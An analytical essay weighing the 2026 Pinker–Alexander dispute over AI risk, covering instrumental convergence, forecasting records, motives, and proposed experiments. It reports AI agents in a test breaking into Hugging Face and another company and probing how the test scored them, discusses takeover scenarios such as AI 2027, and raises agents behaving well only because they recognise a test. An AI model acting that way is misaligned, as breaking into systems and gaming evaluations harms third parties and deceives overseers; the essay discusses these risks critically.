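Pinker's best-known objection, which he made in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, is that thinking and wanting are separate. He argued that humans like to dominate each other because they evolved by competing, and that a machine people design has no such history. According to IT之家's summary, his letter repeats the charge that scenarios such as the paper clip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

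Most proponents agree that thinking and wanting are separate. They worry that almost any aim would give a system reason to seek power, whether or not it enjoyed power. So when Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", he was answering a similar but different argument. On LessWrong, readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained about this line and wondered whether he had ever come across instrumental convergence.

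Pinker gave a better reply in *Enlightenment Now*, where he argued that balancing conflicting goals is part of intelligence, so a machine clever enough to take over the world wouldn't be foolish enough to turn it into paper clips. This does engage with the proponents' argument, because seizing power looks attractive mainly to a system that gives little weight to anything except its aim. Katja Grace makes a similar point with her example of planners that try to make Walmart profitable without ever considering a takeover.

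Proponents answer that a system could understand exactly what people want and not care. According to Robbins's satirical scorecard, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Alexander believes a machine can have goals its builders did not intend.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both men. The agents showed no sign of a drive to dominate anyone, and seem mainly to have been trying to find out how a test was scoring them. Singal describes a message in which one agent told another to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath", which is unlike the behavior of an alpha male. But the agents also broke into another company for the sake of a test, so they failed to balance their goals in the way Pinker expects of intelligent systems. Pinker and Alexander most need to argue about whether a more capable system would weigh its goals more sensibly or pursue a narrow one more effectively.

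### Careful engineers

Pinker also expects people to keep control. In *Enlightenment Now* he thought it absurd that engineers brilliant enough to build such a machine would put it in charge of the world without testing it. Robbins adds that he counts AI's dependence on human-made chips and electricity as insurance. Alexander thinks people will hand over power themselves. This is the checkpoints argument again, and it still has to show that people will keep control, not only that they can.

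Pinker's second admission matters more here than his first. An argument that careful engineers will keep AI safe depends on the engineers being careful. Someone who believed that argument and has since seen companies behave recklessly should now think the risk is higher, even if he has learned nothing new about how machines form goals.

Pinker responds by recommending careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. These are sensible proposals, but he would also need to say how likely governments and companies are to adopt them in time.

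### What a failed forecast shows

Pinker made two separate claims, one about how capable AI would become and one about what capable AI would do. Critics who think he was wrong about GPT-4 can't conclude from that alone that he is probably wrong about catastrophe.

Take an invented sceptic who in 2022 saw a 10% chance that AI would far outperform people this century, and a 1% chance that such an AI would take control. His estimate of the risk was

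$$0.10 \times 0.01 = 0.001,$$

or 0.1%. After a few years of surprises he raises the first number to 80%. The risk is now 0.8%, which is eight times higher and ought to bother him. But no amount of further progress can take it above 1% unless he also changes the second number.

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's long exchange separated the two claims in this way. The two groups largely agreed about how capable AI would be by 2100 but still disagreed widely about the risk of existential catastrophe.

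A failed forecast can count indirectly against the second claim if both came from the same theory. Pinker thinks of a mind as a set of mechanisms, each of which has to come from somewhere. Someone who holds that view might expect that engineers would have to build arithmetic, translation and common sense one at a time, and that a drive for power would appear only if somebody built it in. But general training produced arithmetic, translation and common sense together, which should make that person less confident that it couldn't also produce something like a drive for power. This is a modest reason to doubt Pinker's argument about motives, and it doesn't measure the risk.

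### Alexander's record

Alexander was right in 2022 that larger models would stop making GPT-3's mistakes. The same year, he bet a reader that an image generator would correctly draw at least three of five elaborate scenes within three years. He claimed victory after three months, withdrew the claim when readers objected that the pictures didn't match the descriptions, and won the bet in 2025.

*AI 2027* has done less well so far. Pinker's essay *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published on 23 November 2026, opens with the forecast's "race" ending, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker points out that *AI 2027* had given 2027 as the most likely year, which was then about six weeks away.

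That remark is misleading, because it comes straight after Alexander's estimates of the chance of extinction. The authors meant the year in which people would build human-level AI, and the passage Pinker quotes puts the killing in 2030. They had also said that their median dates were later than 2027. But in December 2025 the group made its forecast for fully automated coding several years later, so the story's dates do look too early.

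How much credit should Alexander lose if 2027 passes without human-level AI? Suppose he had given it a 25% chance by then and a sceptic had given it 1%. (Both numbers are invented.) If it arrives, the evidence favours Alexander by 25 to 1. If it doesn't, it favours the sceptic by

$$\frac{0.99}{0.75} = 1.32,$$

or about 4 to 3. This is how probabilities are supposed to work, but it means that a bold forecaster can be wrong several times before anyone has much reason to trust him less. Readers should keep a count.

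A story this detailed is also almost certain to be wrong, since each added detail, such as another factory or drone, makes it less probable. Pinker can fairly call it preposterous, and Alexander, who helped write it, can't object when critics examine the details. But humanity could lose control in many other ways, and Pinker would need a more general argument to rule those out.

Nobody can score Alexander's main number, his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI, which Pinker reports as between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker calling such figures "moods with decimal points", and Carlsmith admitted something similar about his own estimate. It would be more useful to ask Alexander for his probability at each step, as Nate Soares gave his.

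Alexander's correct forecasts, like Pinker's mistakes, were about capability. Both are weak evidence about whether machines will seek power or stay harmless.

### Honour and motives

The two men used to be polite about each other. In *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, Pinker (2021) rated Alexander's essays above 99% of mainstream opinion pieces. *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations, quotes Alexander's 2019 essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", in which he told people who had lost respect for Pinker over AI that respect didn't matter. They should treat Pinker as a black box that produces ideas, keep the good ones and throw away the rest.

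By that standard, Pinker's honour is irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. In 2026 Alexander wrote that he would enjoy watching Pinker squirm on a stage while Alexander read Pinker's sentences back to him and asked "Really? Really?" after each one. He said openly that this would be for his own satisfaction. His evidence about GPT-6 is as good as it would have been in a friendlier letter, though a reader who likes Pinker may stop before reaching it. Pinker used "Really? Really?" as the heading for the first part of his November essay and gave *AI 2027* the same treatment.

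Alexander complained that Pinker had spent years making or repeating personal attacks on people who worry about AI, including remarks that they are male and live unconventional lives. In his letter, Pinker apologised for any offence and said that he had never called Alexander names and that his main contribution had been a set of arguments. Both statements could be true even if he had also shared other people's insults, so he answered a related charge rather than the one Alexander made.

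Pinker had earlier mixed criticism of an argument with criticism of the people making it. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his view that people who worry about AI build a chain of abstract reasoning with one dubious assumption after another. That is a fair objection to some arguments, though he would need to name the assumptions. He also said that these people share a "bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of effective altruism, but their membership is irrelevant to whether the assumptions are true.

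Alexander dislikes arguments from motive when critics aim them at his own side. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published nine days after his letter, Alexander (2026) answers people who think AI companies issue warnings to raise their share prices. He replies that researchers outside the companies are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. These are good replies. His letter hadn't quite broken his own rule against arguing from motive, because calling someone's conduct dishonourable is different from saying that his arguments must therefore be wrong. But readers can easily infer the second from the first.

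### What moved, and what they could have tested

The exchange narrowed the dispute about capability, since Pinker now accepts that he underestimated language models. It also showed that the two men agree on a good deal. IT之家 reports that the dangers Pinker takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints, and the last is close to what Alexander fears. Robbins thinks both want regulation and neither wants a ban. That may overstate their agreement, because the same scorecard lists Alexander as favouring a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if safety research fails. In June he also called for an international agreement to slow AI down.

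They made much less progress on whether a capable system would take power that nobody had given it. Pinker's idea of betting on something verifiable would have suited this question well. An independent group could give each new generation of AI agents long, ordinary tasks in which taking someone else's computing power or passwords would help, and record how often the agents do it. If Pinker is right that intelligence includes balancing goals, the rate should fall as models improve. Alexander should expect it to hold steady or rise unless companies find a real solution.

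Suppose Alexander gave a 60% chance that the rate would rise over the next two generations, and Pinker gave 10%. A rise would favour Alexander by 6 to 1. Any other outcome would favour Pinker by 0.9 to 0.4, or a little over 2 to 1. A reader who began by giving each view a 50% chance would end up 86% confident in Alexander's after a rise, and 69% confident in Pinker's otherwise.

The loser would have an obvious excuse. Alexander could say that the agents behaved well only because they had recognised the test, and Pinker could say that stealing a password is far from taking over the world. They would have to agree beforehand how much weight to give each excuse, and perhaps also count break-ins outside the laboratory.

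Pinker's point about experiments would be easier to test. Researchers could give an AI and a team of specialists the same unsolved laboratory problem and let each run up to fifty experiments. If the AI needs five where the specialists need fifty, having to observe the world is a weak limit on what intelligence can do. If it needs forty-five, Pinker has identified a strong limit, and stories in which an AI invents a new weapon within weeks become much harder to believe.
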